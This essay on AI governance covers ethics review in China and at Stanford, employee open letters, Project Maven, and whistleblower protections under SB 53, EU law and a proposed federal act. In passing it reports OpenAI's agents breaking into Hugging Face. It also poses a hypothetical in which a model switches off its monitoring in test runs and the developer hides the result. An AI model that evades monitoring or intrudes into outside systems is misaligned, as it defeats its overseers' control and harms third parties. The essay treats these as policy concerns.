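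The aims also overlap, even though one system belongs to a university and the other to an authoritarian state. China's measures provide for training, consulting and help for small companies as well as supervision. The industry ministry's explanation of the measures (2026) presents ethics review partly as a way to protect the high-quality development of the industry. Stanford's panel has some power to compel researchers because it controls access to funding. The larger difference is that, after a refusal, a Stanford researcher can look for another funder, while a Chinese developer has no lawful way to continue the project in mainland China.

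### A committee that judges its employer

A company's ethics committee decides whether the company may proceed with work that could be very profitable. Most members may be employees whose pay and promotion depend on the managers who want the project approved. The company is required to let them work independently, but that does not remove the pressure, and a few outside members can't outvote the rest.

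Stanford's panellists also judge colleagues at their own university, but the university loses little if they refuse a project, because HAI can give the money to another one. A frontier developer might lose months of work or its lead over a rival from a refusal. Institutional review boards are therefore only a partly reassuring precedent. Many belong to the institution they review and do sometimes stop studies, but a single study is rarely as important to a university as the next model is to an AI company.

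A service centre's reviewers are separate from the company's managers, but the company chooses the centre and may prefer one that approves projects easily. The United States has had the same problem with commercial review boards, which some sponsors pay. In 2009 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, submitted a fictitious study of a surgical gel to three such boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. Government supervision of the Chinese centres might prevent such a failure, but only if officials check the quality of the centres' decisions as well as their paperwork.

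There is still a good argument for an internal committee, because its members can talk to the engineers and see unpublished results, and they may hear about a change of plan months before an outsider would. In China, outside experts can then check the committee's decision in the listed cases. But the list has large gaps, and an exemption may cover the most prominent products.

The arrangement would be stronger if the authorities assigned the service centre instead of letting the company choose it. They could also send a random sample of ordinary projects to outside experts for a second review. If the sample were 5%, a committee that approved 40 poor projects could expect two of them to be examined. The company could not know in advance which ones, so it would have a reason to take all 40 seriously.

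### Ethics review as political control

CSET describes the Chinese draft as a way to confirm that technology does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The measures list "public order" among the things that AI might put at risk, though they don't use CSET's phrase. They also require a second review for systems that can influence public opinion or help people mobilise. An app that helped tenants organise a petition could need this review even if it was honest and broke no law. In that case, experts chosen by the provincial authorities would assess it before its developers could proceed.

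Supporters can reply that most of the review has little to do with politics. European regulators would recognize its questions about discrimination, logs and personal data. Other governments also worry about AI's effect on public opinion, and the EU's code of practice requires developers to assess the risk of large populations being manipulated.

The comparison with Europe is only partly convincing. The EU's code covers manipulation, while the Chinese list covers the capacity to influence opinion by any means, including accurate information. A European developer can also challenge the Commission in an independent court. In China, the Communist Party oversees the courts as well as the ministries, so a developer who thinks reviewers have confused criticism with harm is unlikely to get an independent ruling.

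The American limit on review boards helps to avoid this danger. Once reviewers may consider any effect on society, they can treat a political disagreement as an ethical risk. Stanford reduces the danger by giving its panel little power, but such a panel could not hold back a frontier developer. A government that wants compulsory review could restrict it to specified physical dangers, such as help with weapons or attacks on infrastructure. It could also publish the reasons for each refusal, with technical secrets removed, and let applicants appeal to an independent court.

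## Open letters, refusals and legal protection for employees who report risks

An ethics committee can judge only what a project's staff tell it. Employees can also act without a committee by signing a public letter, refusing a task or reporting a danger to the authorities.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signers passed 1,200 within two days. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice-president for AI safety. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement.

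Pacing the Frontier (2026) says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has a way to slow them all down. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

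They don't describe the tools. These might include a way to measure how much of a company's research is done by AI systems, or a way for outsiders to check how much computing power the company is using for training.

The request is only for preparation, so nobody would have to slow down now. The commentator Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this allowed people to sign even if they saw no need for a slowdown yet. The signers' personal comments differed widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must slow down to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Limiting the request to preparation attracted this wide support, but it also means a government could satisfy the request by paying for research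 and never slow anything down.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that Meta declined to comment on the letter and Google had not responded. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their employer, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of dissent. The signatures are better evidence that senior people at rival companies would accept a common limit. The 2023 pause letter lacked this support.

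### What followed the letter

Much of what happened after the letter had other causes. On 21 July, a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which alarmed Congress and the companies.

Members of Congress introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July and the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The FRONTIER Act, which would require outside reviews of frontier developers, also dates from 23 July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The letter can't have caused any of these bills. The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed in September also had origins before the letter, since the White House had been discussing voluntary safety standards with the companies since at least early July.

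On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. Two days later Trump dismissed their appeals and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The letter may have made it easier for the executives to agree in public, but Amodei had signed it and Altman had called for pacing in July, so neither needed persuading.

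Two developments in November came closer to the request. OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, had changed over time. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI asked other companies to do the same and proposed using the figures to pace development. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes an election that had just given the Democrats both houses of Congress, with AI an important issue for many voters. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had published its own report on the acceleration of AI research that month.

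As of early December, the US government is not known to have started the international effort the signers asked for, though Trump's promise of "joint guardrails" with China could still lead to one.

### Project Maven and the problem of replacement

The best-known refusal by employees of an AI company took place at Google in 2018. Google had a contract with the Pentagon's Project Maven, which used AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and to promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned.

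In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. It then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. The signers changed the company's decision although they were less than 5% of the workforce. Conditions favoured them, because the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, compared with Google's annual revenue of more than $100 billion, and the company was competing hard for AI researchers.

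The protest did not stop the military from getting the technology, because the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Palantir, a software company that does a lot of military work, reportedly took over Google's part. In 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven's main software, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. The protest did change what Google did for almost seven years, until the company removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025.

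Later protests at Google had less success. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but usually not those who protest about a company's customers.

A company that refuses has the same problem as an employee who refuses. In early 2026 Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, because it would have had to drop limits on how its models could be used. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Hundreds of the two companies' employees responded with a joint letter, in which they wrote that the government was trying to make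 each company fear the others would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Anthropic also had to go to court, where a judge granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, according to Zvi's *AI #162*.

The effect of a refusal depends on how many other people could do the work. Suppose a hypothetical project needs 30 specialists and 100 people are qualified. It can continue until 71 of them refuse, though earlier refusals may make it slower and more expensive. Someone who expects only 20 others to refuse would expect to lose her job and change little by joining them. She might also leave the project to less careful colleagues, which gives some worried researchers a reason to stay.

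One solution is a conditional pledge, which takes effect only when enough people have made it. Each specialist could promise to refuse if 70 others do the same, and nobody would risk anything until the total reached 71. A public letter is a weaker version because it shows people how many others share their concern without committing anyone to act. "Pacing the Frontier" avoids the replacement problem differently, by asking for a mechanism that would apply to all the companies at once.

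### The "Right to Warn" letter

A single document can be enough for an employee to report a danger without 70 colleagues joining her. Until recently, her main obstacle was often a contract she had signed.

In 2024 OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who declined to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, so he kept the right to speak, but he could not have known that when he refused.

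In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. They asked the companies to:

- drop any agreement that forbids criticism about risks
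- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism
- not punish employees who go public after other routes have failed

Changing the contracts would have solved only part of the problem. Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and training a model that might escape control was not illegal. A month later, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's confidentiality agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, knows of no public action by the regulator but credits the complaint with influencing later bills, including California's.

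### Protection in California, Europe and Washington

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules cover employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't cover contractors or most engineers who make models faster or more capable.

The law protects reports that the developer's activities pose a catastrophic danger and reports that the developer has broken SB 53. A danger is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high, but they leave out reports of violations, which don't have to meet it.

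An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), she can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager above her or a colleague with authority to investigate. A contract that prevents such reports is unlawful. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report within the company, to a national authority or to the AI Office. They can also go public if they have reasonable grounds to think the danger is imminent, or if the authorities fail to act in time. This protection is much stronger than the EU code's clause on retaliation, but it applies only if the person reasonably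 believes that someone has broken EU law.

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger. The danger would not have to be illegal. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

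In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to speed up his original bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November.

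| | California's SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees with safety duties at frontier developers | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers |
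| Whom they can tell | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | The company, national authorities, the AI Office, and sometimes the public | Congress, the Justice Department, managers |
| Main gap | No protection for telling journalists or outside evaluators | Difficult to enforce for someone employed in the United States | Not yet law |

### An engineer who finds a concealed result

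Suppose a San Francisco engineer at a large frontier developer finds records showing that a new model switched off its monitoring in 6 of 200 test runs. The company's published safety report describes only a later series of runs, in which this never happened.

Her protection depends first on her job. SB 53 covers her if she tests models for dangerous behaviour, but probably not if she works on making training faster, even though she has found the same file. In that case, she could fall back on California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who tells a manager or a government agency about a suspected breach of the law.

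She also has to decide what to report. Under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can be a critical safety incident, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The six runs may therefore not count, and she may not be able to explain how they could lead to 50 deaths. The concealment is a better ground for a report, because SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little more than adopting a safety plan and communicating "honestly about it". An engineer who can show that a company left out an unfavourable result has evidence about whether it communicated honestly.

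SB 53 protects the employee if she takes the matter to her manager or the attorney general, but not if she sends the file to METR or a newspaper. Copying confidential files onto her own computer is risky even if she plans to give them to an official, because the company could dismiss her for copying them and say that her report was not the reason.

If the company sells the model in Europe, omitting the result might also breach the AI Act. A colleague in the Paris office could report it and rely on French law if the company punished him. The engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office too, but a European rule would probably not help her in a dispute with an American employer.

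The proposed federal act would protect her whatever her job, and she could take the file to Congress. She would not need to identify a broken law, but she would need to reasonably believe that the danger was substantial and specific. If her employer's shares trade publicly, she may already be covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron fraud. It protects employees who report that their company has misled shareholders. Reporting a hidden test result could qualify if the result mattered to the value of the business. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so its staff have probably gained this protection.

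These laws let an employee sue after she is dismissed, but they don't prevent the dismissal, and a lawsuit can take years. Under SB 53, once she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The attorney general doesn't have to act on the report, and meanwhile the company can release the model.

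### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which the company had allowed to examine its records.

OpenAI and the fired researchers disagree about the reason. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking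 too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

OpenAI described a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had acknowledged, but it did not publish the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. If the company's account is correct, the three mishandled information and whistleblower law should not protect them. If the researchers' account is correct, SB 53 has a serious gap, because it does not protect employees who tell an outside evaluator. Korbak also said he had warned colleagues for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. SB 53 might protect those warnings, but he would have to connect them to a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

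The researchers also complained that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This could be true whatever the reason for the dismissals. An employee who doesn't know which conversation led to a colleague's dismissal may avoid all such conversations, including those the company wants its staff to have.

A lawsuit against xAI may show how California's older, general law applies to AI safety. xAI dismissed Devin Kim, an early engineer, in September 2025, days before he was due to present safety findings to the company's leaders. The timing doesn't prove retaliation. Kim sued in June 2026, according to the law firm article *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. Because xAI dismissed him before SB 53 took effect, he would normally have to rely on the older law.

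### What employees can do that outsiders can't

Even officials with legal powers have trouble asking for documents they don't know exist, and a single engineer could tell them what to request. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to his office, the company had answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

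Employees can also stop the work if enough of them act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He was back within five days. However, the employees used their power to restore a chief executive whom the board had accused of not being candid with it. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt.

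Equity is one of the main limits on what staff will do. A researcher may have most of her wealth in her employer's shares, and a public warning could reduce their value for her and her colleagues. Some people accept the loss. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, Jacob Coxon pledged to donate his equity after leaving Anthropic in September 2026 and warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade. A public listing makes it easier for employees to sell their shares and leave, although early shareholders usually have to wait several months before selling.

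Visas are another limit. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens whose right to stay depends on their job. A person on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another employer, change her status or leave the country, and a retaliation lawsuit would last much longer.

Secrecy also reduces what employees know, and an engineer who sees only her own part of a project may not recognise a danger. Companies nonetheless have good reasons to restrict access to model weights and details of software flaws, particularly when foreign intelligence services want them.

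### When AI systems do more of the research

AI companies depend on researchers, and their leaders still try to win them over. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, published an essay that appealed to researchers directly. Companies may depend on researchers less as AI systems do more of the research.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the figures are weak evidence of the exact share, but they suggest that it is growing quickly.

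In the earlier example, 71 of 100 specialists had to refuse in order to stop a project that needed 30. If AI systems do enough of the work that the project needs only 10 people, 91 must refuse. The company can also choose the 10 least likely to object. Staff who want enforceable promises from their employers therefore have more bargaining power now than they may have in a year or two.

Automation could have the opposite effect for a few people. If only twelve people have the skills to supervise the AI systems, a project that needs ten of them would stop if three refused. Twelve people can also reach an agreement more easily than a hundred. But the company would have a strong reason to train replacements and could afford to pay each of the twelve a great deal to stay.

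When a team of people runs a test, several of them see a bad result and any of them can report it. If AI agents run the test and summarise the result for one manager, that manager may be the only person who knows about it. Whistleblower laws can't help if the manager then stays silent, because no other employee has anything to report. A legislature could require developers to keep complete records of tests that AI agents run, and could allow outside evaluators to read them without waiting for an employee to come forward.
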